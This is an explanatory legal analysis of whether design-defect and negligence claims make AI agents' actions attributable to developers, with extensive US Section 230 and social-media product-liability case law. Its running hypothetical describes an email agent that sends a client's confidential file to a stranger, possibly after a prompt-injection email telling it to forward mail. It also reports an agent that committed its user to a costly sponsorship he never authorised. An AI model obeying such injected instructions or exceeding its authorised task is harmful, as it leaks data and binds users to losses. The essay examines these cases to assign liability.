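# Do design-defect claims make AI agents' autonomous actions legally attributable to developers?

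## What would it mean for an agent's action to be the developer's in law?

An AI agent is a system that runs on an AI model and carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser, a command line, an email account or a payment service. Agents write software, manage files, buy goods and send messages, but they sometimes make mistakes, such as deleting records the user wanted to keep or entering a computer without its owner's permission. Whoever bears the loss will look for a company to sue. An obvious candidate is the developer, meaning the company that trains or supplies the model or the agent. In the United States, an obvious claim is that the developer sold a badly designed product.

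A design-defect claim comes from product liability, the part of tort law (the law of civil wrongs other than breach of contract) that deals with harmful goods. Plaintiffs have brought such claims against social media companies and now bring them against AI developers. It is easy to misjudge what a successful claim would establish, because "the developer is liable" can mean two different things.

Under direct attribution, the law treats the agent's act as the act of the developer, or of another person or company, much as it treats a letter that a secretary posts on instructions as the employer's. Under defect liability, the developer pays for harm caused by a badly designed product, but the agent's act does not become the developer's own. For example, a carmaker that sells faulty brakes may have to pay for a crash without being treated as the driver.

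Suppose a small accounting firm subscribes to an email agent. An employee tells the agent to tidy a mailbox, and while tidying it, the agent sends a client's confidential file to a stranger, although no person chose to send it.

The client cannot sue the agent, so any dispute over the client's file is about which person or company is liable. Current law has no separate regime for AI systems and treats them as tools, like older software, as Herbosch explains in *Liability for AI Agents* (2025). Some scholars would grant agents limited legal personhood, so that the agents themselves would owe damages. Lawmakers would then have to define what such a person can do, give it property to pay from, and appoint human beings to represent it. Herbosch thinks today's agents are too limited to do without human representatives, which weakens the case for making them persons.

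### Who controls what

When a chatbot drafts an email, the user reads it and decides whether to send it. An agent told to book the cheapest flight to a conference may search several airlines, compare prices, enter the payment details and complete the booking with no further human input, as Yao observes in *Acting with AI* (2026). *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes an agent as working in a loop, in which it plans, acts, looks at the result and adjusts until it finishes the task or needs an answer from a person. What the agent can do depends on its model, instructions, tools, credentials and approval rules, which different parties usually control.

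The model is the trained neural network that works out each step the agent takes. The model developer controls it through training, and companies further down the supply chain mostly use it unchanged.

The instructions are text that the model receives before and during the task, and they come in layers. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) sets out an order of authority in which the model company's instructions rank highest, followed by those of the organisation that deploys the model, and then the user's. Users can neither inspect nor change the layers above their own. The employee who typed a request to tidy the mailbox therefore added the lowest-ranking instructions and had probably never seen the others.

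Tools are the services an agent can call, such as a mail program, a calendar or a file store. The application builder, the company that turns a model into a usable product, chooses which tools to connect, though outside companies often run them and set their own limits on access. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the builder's layer bears the heaviest burden because it accepts the model's recommendations and activates the tools. On this view, that layer is ultimately responsible for protecting the user from harm and resolving any problems involving third parties, while the user is responsible for choosing to use the whole chain.

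Credentials are the passwords and access tokens that open accounts. The deployer, the business or person that puts the agent to work, normally grants them. Deployers often give an agent broader access than its task requires, which security engineers call over-privilege. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) proposes giving the agent a separate identity, the least access that will do the job, and credentials that expire quickly. For example, an agent that only files and deletes messages does not need permission to send them.

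Approval rules determine which actions wait for a person's consent. The builder sets the available options, and the deployer or user can choose only among them. In Anthropic's own applications, a user can set each action to always allow, needs approval or block, so the agent might read a calendar freely but have to ask before sending an invitation. Anthropic concedes that people sometimes tune out repeated requests, so its coding agent can present a whole plan for approval at the start. Most commercial agents let people revise permissions, but *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 research papers and open-source systems, found that few of those systems let people edit or revoke them.

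Engineers often use "harness" for nearly everything around the model. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines it as the software and configuration through which a model receives context, uses tools, keeps track of its work and produces effects outside itself. The term is useful to engineers but poorly suited to legal analysis, because it covers decisions by the builder, the deployer and the user without distinguishing them.

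The client's file could have reached an outsider for several reasons. The model may have confused two similar addresses. The builder may never have made the agent ask before writing to someone outside the firm, or the firm may have switched that question off. An attacker may also have used prompt injection, sending a message to the mailbox with a hidden instruction to forward recent emails to an outside address. The result for the client is the same in every case, but a different party appears to be at fault under each explanation. Yao proposes that courts settle the matter by examining the interaction log, which records what the user asked and what the agent then did, to find the point at which the agent left the task it had permission to do.

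The roles can also overlap. Anthropic, for example, is both model developer and application builder for the agents it builds on its own models. In other cases there may be several deployers, in sequence or side by side, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) stresses that no single company then has a complete picture of how the system works. The EU's AI Act divides duties along this chain, among providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems and deployers. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds the allocation helpful but incomplete, since software providers have in some settings pushed the management of risk onto end users who had little practical control over it. The same article argues that the model's provider is the right party to deal with certain risks, such as an agent reproducing sensitive training data. That is hard to reconcile with the view that the application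 builder has ultimate responsibility. Neither party seems the right one to hold responsible for every failure, since a missing confirmation step is the builder's to fix, while a vulnerability to hidden instructions lies partly in the model.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

American tort law is mostly state law, so its details vary by state. The usual guides are the Restatements, which are summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a private organization. State courts may adopt or ignore them.

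Negligence is the general claim for harm caused by carelessness. Under the standard California jury instruction, Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), the plaintiff must prove that the defendant was negligent, that the plaintiff was harmed, and that the negligence was a substantial factor in causing the harm. To be negligent, the defendant must have owed a legal duty to take care, which the judge decides, and must have been less careful than a reasonably careful person would have been, which the jury normally decides. In deciding duty, the judge asks whether that general category of carelessness is likely enough to cause that kind of harm. The client would not have to show at that stage that anyone could have predicted this particular email to this particular stranger.

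For negligence involving a product, Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1220. Negligence* (2025) adapts the same test by requiring the plaintiff to prove that the defendant designed, made or supplied the product and was negligent in doing so. The jury examines how the company built the agent, including what it tested and which safeguards it left out. The agent's own conduct matters as the way the harm came about.

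Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. Its classic statement is section 402A of the second Restatement, from 1965, which most states adopted. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of an open law-school textbook, reproduces the section. A business that sells a defective product that is unreasonably dangerous to the user or the user's property is liable for the physical harm that results, even if it "exercised all possible care" and had no contract with the victim. But the product must reach the user without substantial change, which could be a real obstacle with agents because deployers routinely add their own instructions, tools and accounts.

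In 1998 the Institute replaced section 402A with *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, whose volume on products sorts defects into three kinds. A product has a manufacturing defect when a unit departs from its intended design. It has a design defect when a reasonable alternative design, meaning a feasible safer version, could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The test for a warning defect is the same, with reasonable instructions or warnings in place of the alternative design. If the builder shipped one copy of the email agent with a corrupted file that made it skip its confirmation step, that copy has a manufacturing defect. If no copy ever had such a step, the claim is for a design defect. If the builder knew that the agent often confused similar addresses and never told its customers, the claim is for a warning defect.

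A plaintiff must prove different things for a manufacturing defect than for a design defect. In *Ford v. Ledesma* (2007), which CALI's chapter reprints, a jury awarded $215,380 to a man whose almost new pickup had lurched out of control, on the theory that the truck had a manufacturing defect. The Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the judge had not told the jurors to ask whether the truck departed from Ford's specifications. Without that instruction, the court reasoned, the jurors might have based their verdict on the truck's design, and in Texas a design claim requires proof of a safer alternative.

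According to a note on the third Restatement by the law firm Reed Smith (1998), only manufacturing defects give rise to strict liability, while claims about design or warnings rest on a standard of reasonableness. Courts differ on the exact test. The distinction matters for AI agents because every customer usually gets the same model and most complaints will concern its design. Herbosch thinks the line between manufacturing and design fits AI badly and would count inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make some of these complaints subject to strict liability.

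Section 402A also covers only physical harm to people and property, and leaking a file causes neither. Negligence law has a similar limit. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court held that a company had no tort duty to guard against purely economic losses, meaning lost money that does not result from physical, emotional or reputational injury to a person or from physical damage to property. An accounting firm that lost the client's business might therefore be unable to recover that loss. A client whose medical bills went to a stranger would have a better argument.

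### The statute about other people's words

American suits against online companies also have to deal with a federal statute, Section 230. According to *Section 230* (Brannon and Holmes, 2024), an overview for the US Congress, the statute was passed in 1996 so that online services could screen out offensive material without becoming legally responsible for what their users post. The year before, a New York court had held a service that screened material responsible for its users' posts.

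The main provision is subsection (c)(1) of the U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*. Under it, no provider or user of an interactive computer service may "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information "provided by another information content provider". Courts read the term "interactive computer service" very broadly. Subsection (f)(3) defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information.

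This is a rule about attribution. It prevents a court from treating one party's words as another's, and it protects a company only to the extent that someone else supplied them. The words "in part" are a problem for an AI developer because, although the client's file came from the mailbox, the agent may have written the covering message. The client's complaint is also less about the file's contents than about where it went.

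### One email, two kinds of claim

To rely on direct attribution, the client must show that the sending was a wrong in itself, for example a breach of a duty of confidence, and that the law treats it as the act of the company being sued. Whether the software was well made is irrelevant to this claim. Agency law, the rules on when one party acts for another, is the natural place to look. Lawyers at the firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, whose analysis PYMNTS summarises in *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), expect courts to ask whether the company or person that deployed the agent authorised its conduct. Here the accounting firm deployed the agent, which worked in the firm's mailbox, at an employee's request and for the firm's purposes. The firm will reply that it asked the agent to tidy, not to send anything, and the case against it will depend on how much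 it permitted the agent to do. The sending is unlikely to be attributed to the developer unless the client can show that the developer was running the agent for its own purposes or kept real control over what it did.

Yao takes a similar case from the *New York Times*. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Whether the promise was his depends on what he had authorised. Arranging access was within his request, but on Yao's reading a sponsorship of that size was not. This analysis does not depend on whether the agent was a defective product.

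If the client sues the application builder for a defective design, the client must show that a feasible alternative, such as requiring confirmation before the first message to any outside address, would probably have prevented the leak, and that omitting it made the agent not reasonably safe. The client must also show a kind of harm that product law or negligence law compensates, which may be the hardest part with a leaked file. The client no longer needs to show that the builder sent anything, or that the firm gave or exceeded any permission. If the builder supplied the confirmation and the firm turned it off, the design claim is weak however bad the leak was.

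If the law treated the agent's acts as the developer's own, the developer would be liable for every wrongful email, however carefully it designed the agent. Under defect liability, a developer whose design was reasonable owes nothing, even though the agent sent the file. The two kinds of liability can also fall on different companies for the same email, with the firm liable for sending it and the builder for the design. Yao complains that public debate tends to cast either the user or the company as solely responsible, when tort law has long had rules for dividing a loss among several defendants according to fault. The firm and the builder may have already divided the loss in their contract, but lawyers at Frankfurt Kurnit point out that such contracts do not bind consumers.

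## How do courts separate a platform's own design from what its users post?

Section 230 covers only information that someone else supplied, so a person harmed through an app has good reason to sue over how the company built it, and the company has good reason to reply that the suit is really about its users' posts. Judges have to decide which description is right.

Most of the rulings come from the federal courts of appeals, which each cover a region called a circuit. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and most other western states, has decided many of the leading cases. The Supreme Court has not settled the matter. In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), it heard an appeal about Section 230 and recommendation algorithms but resolved the case without deciding how the statute applied.

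The usual starting point is the Ninth Circuit's *Barnes v. Yahoo!, Inc.* (2009). Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her on a Yahoo website. She sued on two theories, which EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, describes. One was that Yahoo had taken on the job of running the service and did it carelessly. The other was that Yahoo had promised to delete the profiles and broke its promise. The court held that Section 230 protects a defendant when three things are true:

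1. The defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service.
2. The plaintiff's claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker.
3. The information at issue came from another information content provider.

Nearly every online company provides such a service, so the disputes are about what counts as publishing and who supplied the information. The court rejected Barnes's negligence claim because deciding whether to take down a profile is something publishers do. It said a plaintiff cannot avoid the statute "simply by changing the name of the theory from defamation to negligence" (quoted in Kachmar, 2009). But it allowed the claim about the promise to proceed, because anyone who makes a promise can owe a duty to keep it, whether or not they are a publisher.

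### A dating app and a speed filter

Matthew Herrick had much the same problem as Barnes. His ex-boyfriend created profiles in his name on Grindr, a dating app that matches users by interests and location, and used them to send strangers to Herrick's home and workplace. Herrick's suit against Grindr included a product liability claim that the app was defective because it had no features to stop impersonation. In *Herrick v. Grindr LLC* (2019), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, held that Section 230 barred that claim. Herrick also argued that Grindr had created its own content by tracking users' locations. But he had conceded that the location data came from users' phones, and he had already left the app, so the judges concluded that the data must have come from his ex-boyfriend. The ruling was a summary order, which does not bind later courts, and the Supreme Court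 declined to review it.

The Ninth Circuit's *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) went the other way. Two 17-year-olds and a 20-year-old died when their car, which had reached 123 miles per hour, ran off the road and hit a tree. Shortly before the crash, one of the passengers had opened the photo-messaging app Snapchat and used its Speed Filter, which prints the user's current speed on a photo or video. Snapchat gave users trophies and other rewards without explaining how to earn them, and many users suspected that a snap at 100 miles per hour would earn one. The parents of two of the victims alleged that Snap knew of the danger from news articles, an online petition, at least three earlier accidents and another lawsuit, and that its warnings against using the filter while driving had not worked.

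The trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230, but the appeals court revived it. The parents relied on a manufacturer's duty to design a reasonably safe product, which the judges considered separate from a publisher's work of reviewing, editing and removing material. Snap could have met that duty without altering anything its users wrote or filmed. The parents also did not object to the photo message itself, writing in their complaint that "the danger is the speeding."

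Both sets of plaintiffs blamed an app's design, though in each case a user did the immediate harm. The cases differ in whether the proposed fix would have restricted what users posted. The safety features Grindr lacked could have helped Herrick only by making it harder for his ex-boyfriend to post the profiles, or easier for Grindr to remove them, so a duty to add those features was a duty to police posts. Snap could have withdrawn the filter, or disabled it in a fast-moving car, without restricting any messages. The harm to Herrick also depended on what was posted, since strangers came to his door because they had read the profiles, but the young men were in danger from the car's speed whether or not anyone saw the snap.

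These contrasts give two tests that courts now use, often without separating them. Under the duty test, courts ask whether the duty the plaintiff relies on would require the company to monitor, change or remove other people's content. Under the content-independence test, they ask whether the harm would exist without that content.

*Lemmon* is also a clear example of defect liability. The parents sued Snap over a product that allegedly encouraged the driver to speed, and nobody argued that the law should treat the speeding as Snap's act. The court left it to the trial judge to decide whether the parents had adequately alleged that the filter caused the crash.

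### When the two tests disagree

Both tests are narrower than they sound. The duty test blocks a claim only if the duty would require the company to check posts, not just because the company might choose to check them in response. On this basis, the Ninth Circuit in *Doe 1 v. Twitter* (2025) allowed a claim about a platform's system for reporting abusive material, since a company can provide a working reporting system without the law dictating what it then removes.

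The content-independence test can't rest on simple causation either, because nobody would have used Snapchat's filter if the app had never carried anyone's photos. The Ninth Circuit accepted this point in *Lemmon* but thought it proved little, since publishing users' content is a cause of nearly everything an internet publishing business does. A more exact test is whether the plaintiff blames the company for what other people's content was like. The parents could not, for example, have argued that Snap was at fault for showing the young men snaps of their friends speeding.

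In *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024), a design claim failed even though it could arguably pass the duty test. YOLO was an app for sending anonymous messages through Snapchat. Carson Bride, a 16-year-old, killed himself after receiving harassing messages on it, and his family and other users argued that the anonymity was a design defect. YOLO could have switched off anonymity without reading any messages, but the Ninth Circuit barred the product claims because it found no harm apart from what other users had written.

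The court did, however, let the plaintiffs' misrepresentation claim proceed. YOLO had told users it would ban harassers and reveal their identities, and it allegedly did neither. Although all the harm came through other people's messages, YOLO's statement, like Yahoo's promise to Barnes, created a duty that had nothing to do with publishing. So content-independence is a condition for design claims but not for every claim.

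*Doe v. Grindr* (2025) has the opposite pattern. A boy sued Grindr because the app had matched him with adult men who abused him. The harm did not obviously depend on anyone's words, since a child introduced to nearby adults would have been in the same danger even if every profile had been accurate and polite. The Ninth Circuit still held that Section 230 barred the claim, because a duty to suppress matches between adults and children would require Grindr to monitor what its users supplied. In a concurrence to the Ninth Circuit's later decision in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), Judge Marsha Berzon struggled to see what introducing people by location has to do with traditional publishing. Her objection is fair, because the *Grindr* ruling makes sense only if "content" includes the bare facts of who a user is and where.

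A plaintiff can sometimes avoid both tests by showing that the company helped make the content. In *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023), a 48-year-old woman alleged that Facebook had kept insurance advertisements from her because of her age and sex. Other companies had written the advertisements, but Facebook allegedly required them to choose the age and gender of their audience, and its own system used those traits to decide who saw what. The California Court of Appeal let her discrimination claim proceed, concluding that Facebook was partly responsible for developing the content and so was itself an information content provider. The Ninth Circuit called this "material contribution" in *Roommates.com* (2008). Under that standard, the company must contribute to what makes the content unlawful, and providing a blank text box that people can misuse doesn't qualify.

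### Whose message is a recommendation?

Courts disagree most about algorithms that choose what each user sees. Other people write the posts, but no one outside the platform decides which posts to show each user.

In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the daughter of a pastor killed in the 2015 Charleston church shooting argued that Facebook's algorithm had helped radicalise the killer. The Fourth Circuit affirmed the dismissal of her suit. The court reasoned that arranging and ranking other people's material is part of publishing it, much as a newspaper editor decides which stories go on the front page.

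The Ninth Circuit reached the same result in *Doe 1 v. Meta*, decided in April 2026. Two Rohingya women sought at least $150 billion for Facebook's alleged part in the violence against the Rohingya, a persecuted minority in Myanmar. They alleged that its algorithm promoted the posts that drew the most reactions, and that likes and comments then taught people to write more such posts. The court gave the example of a user who posts a curry recipe and a false story about a Rohingya conspiracy. The story gets more shares and angry replies, so the algorithm shows it to more people, and the user next posts a similar story instead of a recipe.

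The plaintiffs called this a flaw in product design and relied on *Lemmon*. The court disagreed because the speed filter in *Lemmon* had affected drivers directly, without any other user's post in between, whereas here the posts themselves had allegedly incited the violence. The plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged that the algorithm treated anti-Rohingya posts differently from other posts that got the same reaction. They also complained that people could not report posts in Burmese. This resembled the claim that had survived against Twitter, but the plaintiffs had barely argued it, and the court treated it as forfeited.

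*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), from the Third Circuit, which includes Pennsylvania and New Jersey, is the main decision on the other side. TikTok's algorithm had shown a ten-year-old girl videos of the "Blackout Challenge", which encouraged viewers to choke themselves, and she died attempting it. Under the content-independence test, her mother should have lost, because the harm came from what was in other people's videos. The court instead relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court had held that platforms make their own expressive choices when they select and order posts under their own standards, and that the First Amendment protects those choices. The Third Circuit reasoned that if a recommendation is TikTok's own speech under the First Amendment, it must also be TikTok's own speech under Section 230's immunity, which covers only information "provided by another".

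*Anderson* comes closer to direct attribution than any of the design rulings because it treated the output of an automated system, which no employee had chosen for that child, as the company's own expression. In *Lemmon*, the company faced a claim for building a tool that led someone else to act. The *Anderson* ruling removed a defence but did not make TikTok liable. The mother would still have had to prove that recommending the videos was a legal wrong that caused the death.

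It is hard to predict how long the circuits will stay divided. All three judges in *Doe 1 v. Meta* followed precedent while criticising it. Berzon, joined by Judge William Fletcher, would limit "publisher" to traditional activities such as deciding whether to publish, withdraw or alter material, and would follow *Anderson*. Judge Ryan Nelson also thought the court had read the statute too broadly, but he saw a clearer case for liability when an algorithm is tailored to each individual than when it boosts whatever is popular. Berzon saw no reason for that distinction. *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* (Curley, 2026) reports that the women asked the full court to rehear the case and that Meta opposed the request in June.

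### One app, many features

In November 2023, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled in the federal social media addiction litigation, which combines suits by children, school districts and states against Meta, Google's YouTube, TikTok and Snap in one California court. The companies wanted all the claims dismissed, and the plaintiffs wanted to keep them whole. She considered each alleged defect separately, asking what the companies would have to do to fix it, because she thought a single ruling on whether "the design" is immune would be too crude for apps with hundreds of features.

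| Alleged defect | Does Section 230 bar the claim? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Weak age checks and parental controls | No | The company can change how accounts work and leave posts alone |
| No tool for users to limit their own time | No | Users who set a limit make that choice themselves |
| Accounts that are hard to delete | No | Closing an account doesn't require judging anyone's posts |
| Filters that alter a user's appearance, without labels | No | The company built the filter and could label the result |
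| Poor tools for reporting predators and abuse material | No | The company can improve reporting without a duty to remove particular posts |
| No default limits on session length, or blocks at night and in school hours | Yes | The company would have to publish less of what others post |
| A feed with no end | Yes | The same |
| Recommending children's accounts to adults | Yes | Recommending accounts is publishing them |
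| Algorithms that promote compulsive use | Yes | Choosing which posts to show is publishing |
| Notifications timed to draw users back | Only for notifications about other people's posts | The First Amendment protected the companies' notifications about their own content |

A time limit that the user chooses and one that the company imposes might use almost identical code, yet only the claim about the missing user-chosen limit survived. The distinction is sound under the duty test, because a law that forces a company to stop showing posts after an hour regulates how much it publishes. But a child who can't stop scrolling is harmed in much the same way whichever limit is missing, and the harm may not depend on what any post contains. The two tests therefore also give different answers about endless feeds.

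Failure-to-warn claims were harder to classify. A duty to warn users that a product may be addictive doesn't require a platform to remove or change any posts, which suggests that Section 230 shouldn't matter. According to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026), Gonzalez Rogers was sceptical of the plaintiffs' "novel" warning theories in later rulings but let them continue "for now" because the litigation was at an early stage and the law was in flux.

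Caitlin Burke of Stanford studied seventy complaints from this litigation to see how plaintiffs described harms involving algorithms, notifications and image filters in product liability terms. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Burke on Section 230 and Design Defects* (2026), Burke thinks the litigation opens an important path around the traditional Section 230 framework. The 2023 ruling suggests that this path covers less than the complaints did, since the judge blocked the claims about the feed and the algorithm, the features most central to keeping users' attention.

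### What the jury decided in K.G.M. v. Meta

State courts have been hearing similar cases. K.G.M., a 20-year-old Californian, testified that she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and that compulsive use had damaged her mental health. Her suit against Meta and YouTube became the first of the addiction cases to reach a verdict, after Snap and TikTok settled with her. Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court had rejected strict product liability in these cases but allowed negligence claims. She took a broader view of design than the federal judge, reasoning that the allegedly addictive features affected children regardless of what the posts contained.

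The jurors had to decide whether each company was negligent in designing or operating its platform, whether that negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M., and whether the company had failed to warn of a danger it knew or should have known about. Kuhl told them not to hold the companies responsible for the content of the posts and videos K.G.M. had seen. In March 2026 the jury found against both companies on all these points. It awarded $3 million in compensation, assigning 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 per cent to YouTube. It also found that both had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, and added $3 million in punitive damages, $2.1 million of it against Meta.

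Meta then asked Kuhl to throw out the verdict, arguing that K.G.M. had been addicted to third-party content and not to the platforms themselves (Varona, 2026, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). Kuhl refused (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, 2026, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*), and YouTube followed within days (ABC News, 2026, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*).

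The verdict is good evidence that jurors will accept a design theory when a judge tells them to disregard the posts. It is weaker evidence about Section 230, because jurors don't decide what the statute covers and there is no way to tell whether they separated the pull of an endless feed from the pull of its videos. The ruling on appeal should be a more useful guide to Section 230.

Meta tried to appeal Gonzalez Rogers's rulings before trial, arguing that Section 230 gives a company immunity from being sued at all. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeal and held that the statute provides only a defence to liability, as the Tenth Circuit had held in 2016. A company that loses a Section 230 argument at the start must normally wait until the case ends to appeal. The judges did not decide whether the design claims were sound, as EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't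 Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) also notes.

In November, New York's highest court dismissed design claims by survivors and relatives of victims of the 2022 racist shooting at a Buffalo supermarket. The plaintiffs alleged that social media companies had helped to radicalise the gunman by engineering their platforms to promote extreme content and compulsive use. *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting* (Peltz, 2026) reports that the court split four to three. The majority held that the shooting was not a "natural and foreseeable consequence" of design decisions by Meta, Alphabet and Reddit. The dissenting judges thought the families had alleged enough to continue, and pointed to the gunman's diary, in which he called himself an online "addict". K.G.M. complained of harm to herself from her own use of the apps, whereas the Buffalo families had to trace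 their loss through another person's crime. A design claim can fail at that step even if Section 230 does not bar it.

The Supreme Court has stayed out of the dispute since *Gonzalez*. It declined to review both *Bride* and *Doe v. Grindr* in 2025.

### Is "design" another word for publishing?

Critics of these rulings think that plaintiffs are relabelling complaints about speech. They argue that everything a platform does with posts involves a design decision, so a clever lawyer can describe any failure to remove a post as a missing safety feature. Techdirt's *Why The Ninth Circuit's Decision In Lemmon V. Snap Is Wrong* applies this argument to the speed filter. It contends that the filter only helped users document how fast they were going, that Snap had warned them not to snap and drive, and that the parents were really objecting to a user's expression. In Technology & Marketing Law Blog's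 *The Ninth Circuit's Confusing Ruling Over Snapchat's Speed Filter* (2021), law professor Eric Goldman saw two possible readings of the decision. One was that Section 230 never applies to a claim of defective design. Goldman thought it more likely that the statute still applies whenever the alleged defect produces third-party content, which would cover most lawsuits.

Goldman's second reading has held up well. The Ninth Circuit has answered the charge of relabelling by agreeing that labels don't matter and looking at what the claim requires. The court explained in *Lemmon* that no liability could have existed without third-party content in the earlier cases where creative pleading had worried it, whereas the parents' claim didn't depend on what message, if any, a user of the filter sent. It applied the same reasoning against the Rohingya plaintiffs in *Doe 1 v. Meta*. It thought that calling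 Facebook a "product" only obscured the fact that the harm came from what users had written, so the statute barred the plaintiffs' claims even though they alleged a design defect.

The courts have the stronger argument on the speed filter, because the parents could have proved the same case if the passenger had never pressed send. The critics' argument is stronger for features that work only because other people's posts are interesting. Meta's point about K.G.M. concerns such a feature, since nobody would scroll through an endless feed of blank pages. But a feature can need content to work without the content being what caused the harm. Evidence that separates the feature's effect from the content's would help, such as a comparison of how long children watch the same videos with and without automatic play. A plaintiff who has only the videos has a much weaker case.

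Critics also worry about cost. Masnick and Beadon, in *Section 230 stories*, a collection on the site Techdirt, argue that the statute's main value was to end bad cases as early as possible, and that treating it as only a defence to liability removes this benefit. The digital rights group EFF calls the August ruling absurd for similar reasons. Their complaint is more about timing than design, but it affects how useful the tests are, because a company that would win under both may still settle if it has to pay for a trial before it can appeal.

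### Applying the test to other systems

Nothing in these tests is peculiar to social media. For any online system whose maker might rely on Section 230, a court can work through the following steps:

1. Identify the change that the plaintiff says the company should have made. "Disable the speed filter in a moving car" is specific enough to test, and "make the app safer" is not.
2. Ask who supplied the information on which the claim depends. If the company created it, or contributed materially to what made it unlawful, Section 230 does not protect the company. Courts disagree about whether a company's automated recommendations are its own information.
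3. Ask whether the change would oblige the company to monitor, remove or rearrange what other people supplied. If it would, the statute bars the claim in most courts.
4. Imagine that everything other people supplied had been harmless. If the injury disappears, the design claim probably fails, although a claim that the company broke a promise may survive.
5. If the claim is still standing, apply ordinary tort law, including proof that the design caused the harm.

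The accounting firm's email agent sent a client's confidential file to a stranger. The builder could have made the agent ask before writing to a new address without inspecting anyone's messages, so a claim over the missing confirmation passes the third step. If an attacker had instead sent the firm an email with hidden instructions, the client might argue that the builder should have screened incoming mail. That claim looks more like Herrick's, because the builder would have to examine what outsiders wrote and block some of it. It might still survive, since the complaint is about what the agent did with the message, not the builder's decision to deliver it. The second step is the unsettled one for AI, because the agent, not another person, wrote the covering note and chose its recipient.

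## Are a model's words and an agent's actions the developer's own conduct?

When a user posts a false rumour on a social network, the company running the network can point to that user as the author. A chatbot's developer has a harder time pointing to another author, because the user only typed a question and the model composed the answer. Agents raise a further difficulty because many of their actions, such as deleting a folder or paying a bill, are not statements.

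To apply Section 230, a court therefore has to decide who is responsible for the model's output. A decision against the developer on that question would only remove a defence, as in the TikTok case, and the plaintiff would still have to establish direct attribution or defect liability.

### One housing website, three answers

The leading explanation of the statute's words "creation or development" and "in whole or in part" comes from *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008). Two fair housing groups sued Roommate.com, a website that matched people renting out rooms with people looking for one, under federal and California laws against housing discrimination. Chief Judge Alex Kozinski, writing for the majority of an eleven-judge Ninth Circuit panel, reached different conclusions about different parts of the site.

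Subscribers had to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, and give their preferences for a housemate on the same points. The company wrote those questions, so they were its own content, and Section 230 gave it no protection for asking them.

Subscribers chose their answers from menus, and the site displayed the answers on profile pages. The company argued that the subscriber took the last step before a profile appeared. Kozinski replied that a cinema projectionist also pushes the last button, but that does not make him the film's sole producer. The company was partly responsible for the profiles because it required answers and limited the choices. It also had no protection for a search system that used those answers to decide which listings each person could see.

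Section 230 did protect the company for what subscribers wrote in an open text box headed "Additional Comments." Some subscribers stated racial preferences there, but the company had not asked for them, and it could not have picked out the unlawful comments without reading every one.

The majority had difficulty defining "development". A broad reading would cover almost anything a website does with users' material, including ranking search results, and would eliminate the immunity, while a narrow reading would add nothing to "creation". The majority chose a middle reading, in which a company develops content by "materially contributing to its alleged unlawfulness". An editor who corrects the spelling in a libellous message keeps the immunity, but one who makes a message libellous by removing the word "not" from a statement that someone did not steal a painting loses it. A search engine that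 answers a query for a "white roommate" only provides a neutral tool. In close cases, the majority wanted courts to favour immunity.

Judge Margaret McKeown, joined by two colleagues, dissented. She thought that the majority had confused immunity with the question of whether the company had broken the housing laws, and that Congress meant to protect the sorting and searching of users' information. The first criticism has some force, since a judge can't say who contributed to the illegality without some idea of what was illegal. But the majority kept the two questions formally separate and sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether the company had broken any law.

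### Who wrote the chatbot's answer?

In the Roommate.com case, subscribers supplied the initial facts, and the judges asked what the company had added. With a chatbot, the first question is whether anyone other than the company supplied the answer. *When the Algorithm Speaks for Itself*, an article about the ChatGPT litigation by trial lawyer Christopher Jacobs, sets out both positions on that question.

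Plaintiffs can argue that a language model composes new sentences. If so, they may not need the material-contribution test, because "creation" is enough under the statute. Even if the user's prompt counts as a contribution, the developer chose the training data, trained the model to prefer some answers over others and often wrote standing instructions for it, so the words "in part" would cover the developer.

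Developers can reply that a model calculates likely sequences of words from patterns in text that millions of people wrote, and so resembles a search engine that summarises what it finds while the user decides what to look for. Section 230 gives this argument some textual support because its definition of a protected service includes software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content" or reorganise it. Developers also do not pick the individual sentences. *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (National Law Review, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that developers do not know precisely why a model chooses certain words over others.

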